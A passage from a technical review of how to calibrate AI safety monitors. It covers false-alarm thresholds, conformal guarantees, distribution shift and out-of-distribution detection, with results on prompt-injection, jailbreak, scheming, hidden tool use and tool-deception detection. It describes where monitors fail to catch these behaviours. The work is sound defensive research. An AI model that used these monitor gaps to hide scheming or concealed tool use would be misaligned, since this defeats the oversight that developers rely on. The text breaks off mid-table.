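Solving for α instead gives the smallest budget that can be certified with m units, 1 − δ^(1/m). With the 23 units from ST-WebAgentBench, this is about 12%, so neither of the study's budgets can be certified. Gao's procedure then sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor abstains, raising no alarms at all, false or true. Its AUROC of 0.874 does not reflect this failure.

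These minimum sizes also produce a strict threshold, because the developer has to use the highest calibration score. With more units, a lower one is safe. The developer can use the r-th highest score if

Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, the certified threshold is the fifth-highest score. It leaves four calibration scores above it, compared with ten under the ordinary quantile rule.

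The average true FPR is r/(m + 1), or 1.7% with 59 units and 3.9% with 1,000. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, detection is about 81% and 89% at those rates. A developer who knew the exact distribution could use the full 5% and detect 91%.

Having enough cases does not guarantee a useful threshold, particularly if the monitor produces only a few distinct scores. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts an agent's progress on a task into a limited number of risk states. At a 10% budget, it never raised an alarm in 25 of 48 combinations of test configuration and random seed, because successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that raising alarms on it would have exceeded the budget.

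### Why variants of one template do not count separately

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent results. Suppose a developer has a language model write 20 harmless tasks and then 50 versions of each with different names and dates. If all versions of a task receive the same score, the 1,000 cases provide only 20 independent results, far fewer than the 299 that a 1% budget requires. The chance that all 20 fall below the score that 1% of harmless tasks exceed is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so a threshold set at the highest score would usually be too low. With 20 independent results, the smallest budget the developer can certify is about 14%.

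Real variants usually receive similar but not identical scores, so their value lies between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on average test scores. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 2,500 questions translated from 250 originals. Allowing for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

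Agent benchmarks often use templates to produce new cases with little effort. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) has 3,057 rules for 375 tasks, created from ten policy templates. Adding another rule may require only a new argument, such as a forbidden web address. Gao groups all runs that share a task template into one unit so that variants aren't counted separately.

Methods designed for grouped data also set higher thresholds when there are few groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes one that raises the calibration quantile from 1 − α to (1 − α)(1 + 1/K) for K groups. With 20 groups and a 5% budget, the threshold rises from the 95th percentile to the 99.75th.

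A developer who needs more calibration units should therefore write new tasks instead of new versions of old ones. Even with 299 independent tasks from one generator, the developer can certify a threshold only for that generator's tasks.

### Good ranking with weak detection

Gao distinguishes three reasons why a monitor with a high AUROC may fail as an alarm. There may be too few independent calibration cases, scores for harmful cases may overlap with the highest scores for harmless ones, or calibration data may differ from deployment data. Adding more calibration cases of the same kind directly solves only the shortage. Reducing the overlap requires a better monitor, and correcting the data mismatch requires calibration cases that better represent deployment.

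The next table shows all three settings where a threshold was possible. The text monitors use only the visible text. On the refusal and AgentDojo data, they use it partly through another language model's forecasts. The combined monitors also use activations.

| Data and monitor | AUROC | FPR, 5% setting | Detection, 5% setting | FPR, 10% setting | Detection, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
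| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
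| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% |

On the high-stakes data, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but its detection rate at the 5% setting was only 64.2%. The actual FPR at that setting was 0.7%, because with 69 calibration cases the developer's threshold had to be set at the highest score. At the 10% setting, the same monitor caught 74.2% with an FPR of 2.3%, still below 5%. A larger calibration set could therefore have raised detection by at least ten percentage points within the 5% budget. Adding activations raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%.

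The refusal monitor had 372 calibration cases, so more cases would have helped it less. With activations alone, the certified 5% threshold caught 71.9% of refusals, and a threshold without the confidence requirement caught 74.8%. Most of the shortfall from 80% came from overlapping scores. Some test requests also appeared in the training data, but excluding them lowered the combined monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 70.7%.

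Training a monitor for low false-positive rates may reduce the overlap. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao optimised only the part of the ranking with a false-positive rate below 10%. Overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who selected monitors by AUROC would have rejected the better one for that budget. The approach was not reliable, though, because a version designed for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

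The AgentDojo result is more extreme. The monitor based on mean activations had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. At the 10% setting, it detected four. Part of the contrast arises because this monitor's AUROC compares individual attempts, while its detection rate counts whole cases. For the other AgentDojo monitors, both measures use whole cases. Their AUROC was only about 0.80, and they detected at most two of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, so the difference in units does not explain the weak detection.

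### Thresholds on new AgentDojo tasks

Three AgentDojo monitors also exceeded their false-alarm budgets. At the 10% setting, each flagged 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with at least one safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 raised no false alarms at either setting.

The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so it should produce about four false alarms in 75 new cases. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time if the cases were independent and came from the same distribution. Calibration and testing used the same agent, benchmark and type of attack, but different user tasks. Even this limited change may have made the threshold unreliable.

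The cases may not have been independent, however. *AgentDojo* (2024) pairs every user task in an environment with every attack goal, so many cases share a task or a goal. If a harmless user task tends to produce high scores, it can cause several false alarms at once. The chance of this result would then be higher than 0.17%, and the main problem might be too few independent user tasks rather than a difference in distribution. In that case, adding user tasks to the calibration set would help much more than adding attacks on the same tasks.

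The overall false-alarm rate also hides differences between environments. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those in the Slack environment, where both of its false alarms occurred.

Robot monitors can have the same problem. In *RESCUE*, one monitor ranked failures well but had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5% with a threshold meant to give 5%.

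### Retries and missing cases

In the AgentDojo results, an agent may attempt the same case ten times. An alarm counts as a detection if the attempt was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count towards both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Gao scores all the attempts afterwards, whereas a real system might stop at the first alarm.

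The number of attempts strongly affects the results. At the 5% setting, the text monitor detected 35.7% of unsafe cases with only the first attempt, compared with 5.3% with ten attempts, but the single-attempt figure is just five of 14 cases. When Gao repeated the analysis with each of the ten attempts on its own, detection at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%. Only four of the ten had enough harmless calibration cases to set a 5% threshold. A developer whose agent tries only once would need to collect new single-attempt data.

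The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, short of the target of 40 that Gao had fixed in advance. Gao labelled the result insufficiently supported instead of adding cases later. Two more cases would hardly have changed the finding for the monitor that detected none of the 38. If those cases are independent, the formula for the smallest certifiable budget also gives 95% confidence that this monitor's true detection rate is below 7.6%.

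The two agent studies used one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The AgentDojo study covered one type of attack, and the ST-WebAgentBench study covered only SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Gao did not measure how much work it takes to review false alarms or how much harm correct alarms would prevent. The 80% detection target was chosen for this project, so a monitor that falls short of it could still be worth using where reviews take little work.

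## Statistical guarantees for thresholds, with and without shift

Gao's thresholds came with a statistical guarantee, but three monitors exceeded their false-alarm limits on new AgentDojo tasks. Such a guarantee covers future cases only if they come from the same source as the calibration cases. When they don't, a developer can reweight the calibration cases, adjust the threshold during use, or test after deployment whether the limit has been exceeded. All these methods need data from deployment, and most also need labels.

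### A verifier that scores each step

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that can stop a harmful output before the model has finished writing it. After each step, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation, a second model called the verifier estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

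Subtracting each score from one gives a number that rises with danger. An output sets off an alarm when the highest of these numbers exceeds the threshold τ. Each safe output counts once towards the FPR, however many steps it has.

### Two ways to set the threshold

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

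Here n is the number of safe calibration outputs, R(τ) is the share of them that would set off an alarm, and ε is the limit on the FPR. The added 1/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the next case will cause an error.

Suppose a developer has 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%. Each output has a loss of 1 if it sets off an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. If k of them set off an alarm, the left side of the formula becomes (k + 1)/200, which is at most 0.05 when k is at most 9. The developer therefore lowers the threshold to the tenth-highest calibration score, which leaves nine outputs above it.

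The method also works for losses between 0 and 1 that change in only one direction as the threshold rises, such as the fraction of a document's errors that a monitor misses. To limit misses instead of false alarms, the developer applies the same formula to harmful calibration cases and takes the highest threshold that satisfies it.

Conformal risk control limits the average FPR over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The high-probability alternative, like Gao's procedure, adds a margin so that the true FPR stays within the limit for, say, 95% of those sets. Schirmer and colleagues calculate the margin with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also handles losses between 0 and 1. When every loss is either 0 or 1, the binomial formula that Gao used gives a slightly smaller margin.

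| Rule, with 199 safe outputs and a 5% limit | Calibration errors allowed | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Binomial formula, 95% confidence | 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, 95% confidence | 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that outputs are independent and that no scores are tied. A developer who runs one monitor for a year has only one calibration set, so a 46% chance of exceeding the limit may be unacceptable.

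### Results on mathematics and red-teaming

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitor on mathematical problems, treating a wrong final answer as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a Qwen model trained to judge individual steps of a solution. Both rules kept the FPR within their intended limits.

The comparison was with e-valuator, a more complex method from 2025. It trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate whether the scores so far look more like those of failed or successful outputs. One version exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. Estimation error is a likely cause, because the method's guarantee requires the exact probabilities of the scores, which the classifiers can only estimate.

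On average, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps, much earlier than e-valuator. But each average covers only the wrong solutions that method caught, and e-valuator caught more. If the additional ones were harder to recognise, they would make e-valuator look slower.

On harmful content, the verifier mattered more than the threshold rule. With Llama Guard as the verifier, the detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies from a model. The rate was close to 100% on FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless single exchanges, but the verifier there had been trained on FineHarm's training set, so this high rate may not carry over to other data.

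Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier for Mistral's mathematics with a signal that takes less compute, the lowest probability that Mistral had assigned to any token in a step. With a 30% limit on the FPR, detection fell from more than 90% to about 50%, while the FPR stayed within the limit. A guarantee on false alarms therefore does not ensure that a monitor is useful, since one that raised alarms at random on 5% of outputs would also satisfy a 5% limit.

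### Where exchangeability enters

The guarantee comes from ranking the 199 calibration scores together with the score of the next safe output. If all 200 outputs are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It sets off an alarm only if its score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score, which means it ranks in the top ten. The probability of that is 10/200, or 5%.

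The claim that every rank is equally likely requires exchangeability. The argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate or to follow any particular distribution. It also places no condition on harmful cases when the limit is on false alarms. A limit on misses, however, requires future attacks to be exchangeable with the harmful calibration cases, an assumption that is hard to defend when attackers choose what to send.

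If the calibration outputs are synthetic and the next output comes from a real user, its score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank among the calibration scores. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, a 5% limit puts the threshold near 1.64. If real harmless scores are higher by 1.0, the FPR rises to 26%. More synthetic cases wouldn't help. Neither would the 95% confidence of the high-probability rule, because it covers bad luck in drawing the calibration set, not a difference between the two sources.

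A weaker guarantee holds if the two sources are similar. Their total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A false alarm is such an event, so the average FPR in deployment is at most ε + d. In the example, d is 0.38, so a 5% limit becomes 43%. That is too weak to be useful, and a developer with only synthetic data can't calculate d.

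The choice of calibration unit can also break exchangeability. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, built a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. It checks predictions of an engine's remaining life, each based on a window of 30 operating cycles. Neighbouring windows share 29 cycles, and whether the monitor accepts one window affects how it scores the next.

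When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on individual windows with a 5% target, the monitor flagged 14.0% of clean windows in one part of the test data. When they calibrated on whole engine histories, it flagged 2.7% of clean windows across all the test data. The two percentages come from different sets of engines, but the first method's problem is clear from its design. Gao avoids the same problem for AI agents by using whole tasks as units.

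### Reweighting synthetic cases

If synthetic and real traffic contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, a developer can correct the proportions. The density ratio of a prompt x is

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

A kind of prompt that is ten times as common in deployment gets a weight of 10. For a limit on false alarms, both probabilities refer to harmless prompts. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which

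(W(τ) + w) / (W + w) ≤ ε,

where W is the total weight of the calibration cases, W(τ) is the weight of those above the threshold, and w is the weight of the new case. With equal weights, this is the same rule as before.

The correction restores the guarantee if the developer knows the ratio, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) note in *PromptShift-CRC*. In practice the developer has to estimate it, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt a 90% chance of coming from deployment, that prompt's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. This method requires real prompts but no labels, as long as harmful prompts are rare enough to ignore.

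Large weights leave little usable data. The effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Suppose that 10 of 199 calibration cases have a weight of 10 and the other 189 have a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 118.9 and their squares to 1,001.89, so the effective sample size is about 14. This means the 199 cases provide about as much information as 14 equally weighted ones.

This can disable the monitor. If the new case also has a weight of 10, it accounts for 10/128.9, or 7.8%, of the total weight. That alone exceeds 5%, even with no calibration case above the threshold. So the rule sets the threshold to infinity, and the monitor can't raise an alarm on the kind of prompt that dominates real traffic.

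Reweighting fails for prompts that the synthetic data don't cover. If no calibration case resembles a long legal contract, reweighting has no cases to weight more heavily, and the density ratio for contracts is infinite. Suppose contracts make up 20% of harmless traffic. Perfect reweighting could hold the FPR at 5% on the other 80%, which would contribute 4 percentage points to the overall FPR. The contracts could contribute from 0 to 20 points, so the overall FPR could be between 4% and 24%.

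Synthetic and real prompts may also differ in style throughout. Fomin's classifier, for example, could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier that separates synthetic from real prompts almost perfectly would give nearly all synthetic cases a weight close to zero. In that case, the synthetic set can't stand in for deployment, and the developer should collect real calibration cases instead of adjusting the weights.

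### Slack in a threshold for medical summaries

Thresholds can stay within their limits under shift without any correction. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for medical summaries written by a language model. The monitor shows clinicians the sentences of the original document that seem important but are missing from the summary. Its limit is to miss, on average, no more than 15% of a document's true omissions.

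Thresholds were calibrated on each of five datasets and applied unchanged to the other four. Each cell shows the average percentage of omissions missed.

| Calibrated on | Doctor–patient dialogues | Hospital records | Radiology reports | Discharge records | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Hospital records | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
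| Radiology reports | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge records | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Biomedical articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Nineteen of the 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit on missed omissions, and the other exceeded it by half a point. Bedi and colleagues attribute this to slack in the thresholds. They had used a high-probability rule, so the thresholds missed only 2.1–10.3% of omissions on the datasets they were calibrated on. The radiology thresholds missed 2.1% of omissions on radiology reports, so they stayed within the limit on dialogues and articles even though they missed five times as many there.

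To get this slack on hospital records, discharge records and articles, the monitor had to show clinicians 62–72% of all the sentences in the original document. A monitor that showed every sentence would stay within the limit under any shift. A safety monitor with a strict limit on false alarms has much less room for slack, because it would need a higher threshold and would miss more attacks.

A second part of the monitor uses ordinary conformal risk control to flag unsupported statements in the summary. The researchers calibrated it on the shorter discharge records and tested it on the longer ones. At least one error went unflagged in 17.5% of documents, above the 15% limit, compared with 12.7% for a random split. Longer summaries give the monitor more chances to miss an error. The miss rate for the omission thresholds on the same shift was only 7.6%.

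The guarantee also depends on who labels the calibration data, and here GPT-5 labeled it. Bedi and colleagues rescored 15 doctor–patient dialogues with labels from two clinicians. The share of omissions missed was 3.3% using GPT-5's labels, 6.7% using one clinician's and 21.0% using the other's. The sample is small, and the clinicians disagreed about which omissions were important. Still, a developer who calibrates on labels from a language model has a guarantee only about errors as that model labels them.

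Changing the monitor after calibration can do more damage than changing the data. The omission monitor shows a sentence only if it passes one threshold for importance and another for being absent from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added the absence threshold, the monitor missed 19–50% of omissions on the same datasets, because the second threshold removed sentences that the calibration had counted as caught. To avoid this, their method tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most permissive, and stops at the first pair it can't certify.

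### Thresholds that change during use

An adaptive method adjusts the threshold after each case. Opoku and Banahene use a common version, which starts at the intended error rate α and updates a working rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the score of case t exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. The threshold for the next case is the score that a share αₜ₊₁ of recent cases exceeded. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points and each case without an error raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 cases without an error offset one error.

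After T cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the same settings, this is about one percentage point after 10,000 cases. The result holds for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not. But it guarantees little about any particular period, because the method could allow many errors just after a shift and offset them later with a threshold so high that nothing exceeds it.

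To apply this to false alarms, a developer must know which cases were harmless. Suppose a developer without labels instead adjusts the threshold so that the monitor always flags 5% of all traffic. If attacks rise to 20% of traffic, the threshold goes up until the monitor flags only 5% again, and at most a quarter of the attacks can then set off an alarm.

Opoku and Banahene tested whether weighting recent cases by their similarity to the current prompt helps. Their method also relies more on the latest cases when the prompt is unlike any earlier prompt. Because the long-run bound holds for any weights, a good average error rate isn't evidence that the weights are useful. The weights could help only by reducing errors during a shift or by permitting a tighter threshold.

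For a fixed error rate, the chance that the next case breaks the threshold is at most

α + 2(p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ),

where pᵢ is the weight of past case i, with all weights adding up to 1, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its score distribution and that of the current case. Giving more weight to similar prompts should reduce this sum, but it also reduces the effective sample size. The formula doesn't say which effect is larger.

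The weights made little difference in experiments on simulated data and sequences of real prompts, which included questions answered by a small Qwen model and text continuations scored for toxicity. At equal tightness, the weighted method's average error rate after a shift was within 0.55 percentage points of a simple adaptive method's in every setting. An existing method that combines several step sizes did as well or better in most settings. The weighted method performed about as well as a simple one that used a moderate number of recent cases, and its one advantage was that nobody had to choose that number.

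### When a limit is out of reach

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on structured text generation, such as listing the names in a passage or giving a short answer. The system releases an output if a confidence score is high enough and otherwise withholds it. The limit on average error among released outputs was 10%.

Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for example on TriviaQA and then Natural Questions. Fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did adaptive ones with each of seven step sizes. A third method, which learns the outcome of every output including those it withholds, never broke the limit, but only because it withheld every output in all 16 transfers.

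A short calculation explains why the limit was so hard to meet. Let μ be the average error over all outputs and p the share released. Released outputs have an average error of at most α, and withheld ones have an error of at most 1, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

The system must therefore withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its outputs. In the transfers, μ was between 0.40 and 0.84. With the limit α set to 10%, the system would have had to withhold from a third to more than four-fifths of its outputs, even with a perfect confidence score. The actual scores were far from perfect at ranking errors.

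The third method did release outputs when the limit could be met. It released 65% of one model's JSON records with no errors, and 97% of its name lists when the limit was raised to 40%. Neither case was among the failed transfers, so the study doesn't show the method releasing useful outputs after a large shift.

The adaptive results are also hard to interpret. In Kotte's update formula, an error lowers the confidence needed for release when it should raise it, so the system releases more. This may be a misprint, but if the code contains the same formula, the 14 failures are weak evidence about adaptive methods. Kotte reports that under gradual shifts, the adaptive method broke the limit in one of 25 configurations, compared with 15 for fixed thresholds.

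Kotte also gives an impossibility result for systems that learn outcomes only for the outputs they release. To be certain that its average error will never exceed the limit, whatever shift occurs, such a system must release nothing. It has to decide whether to release each output before learning whether that output is wrong, so an adversary can make the first released output wrong, which puts the average error at 100%.

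Kotte concludes that the developer also needs to see outcomes for withheld outputs. Seeing them helps, because the system can learn how a new kind of input behaves before releasing anything. But the proof doesn't depend on those outcomes being hidden. The same adversary would defeat a system that sees every outcome, because that system also has to decide before seeing the outcome. For the third method, Kotte proves a bound on the average risk of all past cases above a threshold, both released and withheld, but the next case can still come from a new distribution.

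### Testing for a broken limit after deployment

A developer who can't guarantee the error rate in advance can test during use whether it has exceeded its limit. If the limit is 5%, say, checking a running average every day and reacting whenever it is above 5% would produce many false warnings, because random fluctuation will eventually push it over. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that stays valid however often the developer checks.

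The test works like a series of bets that the limit is broken. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + b(z − ε),

where z is the loss, ε is the limit and b is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known. The developer gets a warning when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the limit holds, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however long the test runs.

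Suppose the limit on false alarms is 5%, δ is 0.05 and the bet b is 3. A harmless case that sets off an alarm multiplies the wealth by 3.85, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.85. At a true FPR of 5%, the average factor is exactly 1. If the FPR rises to 20%, the wealth typically grows by about 15% per harmless case and reaches 1/δ = 20 after roughly 21 of them. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 145 harmless cases with a bet of 1. With a bet of 3, the wealth would tend to shrink at that FPR.

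Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to the losses so far. They also let the test use only recent cases, because a long period without problems can delay a warning. For example, after 100 harmless cases at an FPR of 5% with a constant bet of 3, the wealth would typically be so low that detecting a rise in the FPR to 20% would take about 84 cases instead of 21. However, using only recent cases gives an unlucky run more influence on the bets.

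The experiments covered image classification, satellite photographs and data from ship turbines, with shifts that were introduced deliberately or occurred over time. The running average followed the true error rate closely but gave too many false warnings. The betting test kept false warnings within its limit but took longer to respond. None of the experiments used language models, though the mathematics applies to any loss between 0 and 1.

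The test needs the true label of each case after the monitor has made its decision. Getting these labels is often manageable for false alarms, because if attacks are rare, a developer can review every alarm and count the remaining traffic as harmless with little error.

Misses are much harder to test for because the developer has to find harmful cases among the unflagged requests. In the worked example, with one attack per 10,000 requests and a detection rate of 75%, a million requests contain about 25 missed attacks. A reviewer checking unflagged requests at random would have to read about 40,000 to find one. Planting known attacks in the traffic would provide labelled cases with less effort, but the test would measure the miss rate only for those attacks.

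## Unfamiliar inputs and updated models

Out-of-distribution detection compares each input with the monitor's training data to recognise unfamiliar conversations, without waiting for data from deployment. In experiments it catches some new kinds of harm, but it also flags harmless traffic just because it is new. Updating the monitored model causes a related problem, because familiar prompts then produce unfamiliar activations.

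### A benchmark of failures left out of training

Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that their training didn't cover. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). They took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model write replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each reply was. This gave 85,164 labelled conversations.

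The benchmark, called MOOD, tests these guard models on seven kinds of failure that the training data exclude. A language model checked samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

The table shows detection rates for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations of the familiar kind. The last column adds two scores that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is.

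| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With unfamiliarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool or hides a tool's failure | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Uses tools and conceals it | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |
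| Scheming | Recognises a test and plans harm for later | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Reinforces the user's beliefs instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Tries to control the user's actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar harm in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Almost all of that gain came from four sets, and the monitor still missed at least 97% of the cases in the other three.

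The researchers also trained guard models on two other sizes of Gemma 2 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Larger models did better, but adding unfamiliarity scores helped more than increasing model size. The best combination built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model without an unfamiliarity score.

### Computing an unfamiliarity score

One of the two scores is perplexity. The researchers fine-tune a language model on the safe training conversations, then measure how improbable the tokens of a new conversation are, on average, under that model. This works well for sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the reply. But a lie about a failed tool may involve only a few unusual tokens, and averaging dilutes them, as it diluted harmful passages in long prompts for Google's mean probe.

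The other score is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the guard model's activations. The researchers calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the final-layer activations on safe training conversations. A new conversation with activation vector h then has the distance

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe conversations vary little. Suppose safe activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A conversation 2 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 2, while one 0.5 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 5.

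The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_unfamiliar.

The weight λ has to bring the two scores to a similar scale, because Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100 and the guard model's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not reduce detection of familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate. They then set a new threshold on harmless conversations.

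Suppose that λ is 0.1 and the new threshold is 8, and that the guard model classifies a lie about a tool as safe, giving the lie a score of −1. If the lie's distance is 100, its combined score is −1 + 0.1 × 100 = 9, which triggers an alarm. With a distance of 60, the combined score would be 5 and the monitor would miss the lie.

Two alternatives did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models lowered average detection on the unfamiliar sets to 29.5%, because the models made much the same mistakes. Prompting an instruction-tuned model to rate its certainty about a conversation, and adding that rating to the guard model's score, raised detection to only 34.0%.

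### Harmless but new, harmful but ordinary

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar traffic, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. If 5% of an operator's harmless traffic were in Swahili, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag about 5.9% of all harmless conversations instead of the intended 1%. A fair comparison would let the guard model alone flag the same share of harmless conversations, which would also raise its detection rate.

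Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance reduced false alarms on Swahili to 7.6%, still far above the 1% budget, and average detection stayed at 44.8%. This repair needs few examples, but someone has to notice the new group of users and confirm that their conversations are harmless. Because the test contained no harmful Swahili conversations, the guard model's lack of false alarms doesn't prove that it understands Swahili.

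Harmful conversations can also look familiar. In a plot of the largest Qwen guard model's activations, conversations of the familiar kind lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so the Mahalanobis distance added relatively little. Insecure code and tool deception lay further away and showed larger relative gains. But on Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate for insecure code rose only from 0.0% to 1.8% with this score, so most of these cases stayed below the threshold despite being visibly unusual.

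Feng and colleagues also tested whether broader training data would remove the need for such scores. For each of the seven failures, they trained a guard model on the original data plus data from the other six. They compared its detection rate on the omitted failure with the share of cases caught by at least one of six narrower models, each trained on the original data plus data from one of those six failures. The broad model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming but about the same on most other failures. The researchers conclude that more diverse training data helps with only some failures.

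That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Each of the six narrower models is allowed to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the broad model can flag only 1%. If the two approaches detected equally well, the broad model would therefore be the better choice.

### Detectors fitted only to safe data

A more radical approach is to train without harmful examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per monitored model and flagged anything that looked unusual.

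The method relies on two assumptions about activations. One is that each activation combines a small number of concepts, which a sparse autoencoder can approximately recover as features. The other, local sparsity, is that similar safe inputs mostly use the same few features. A detector can then ignore most of the thousands of features, which would otherwise add noise to any measure of distance. The simpler of the two detectors works as follows:

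1. Convert the activations of all safe examples into features.
2. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters and calculate the centre of each.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe data.
4. Assign a new input to the nearest cluster and add up its differences from the centre on the features kept.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The second detector learns which features to use for each cluster and measures how badly they reconstruct the activation. Both detectors also need harmful inputs to lie far from the safe clusters. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how accurately the first detector can learn the structure of safe data, but point out that one can't tell from local sparsity alone whether that structure separates safe from unsafe inputs.

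The detectors were tested on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The supervised probe in the table was also trained on harmful examples. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

| Monitored model | Simple detector | Learned detector | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
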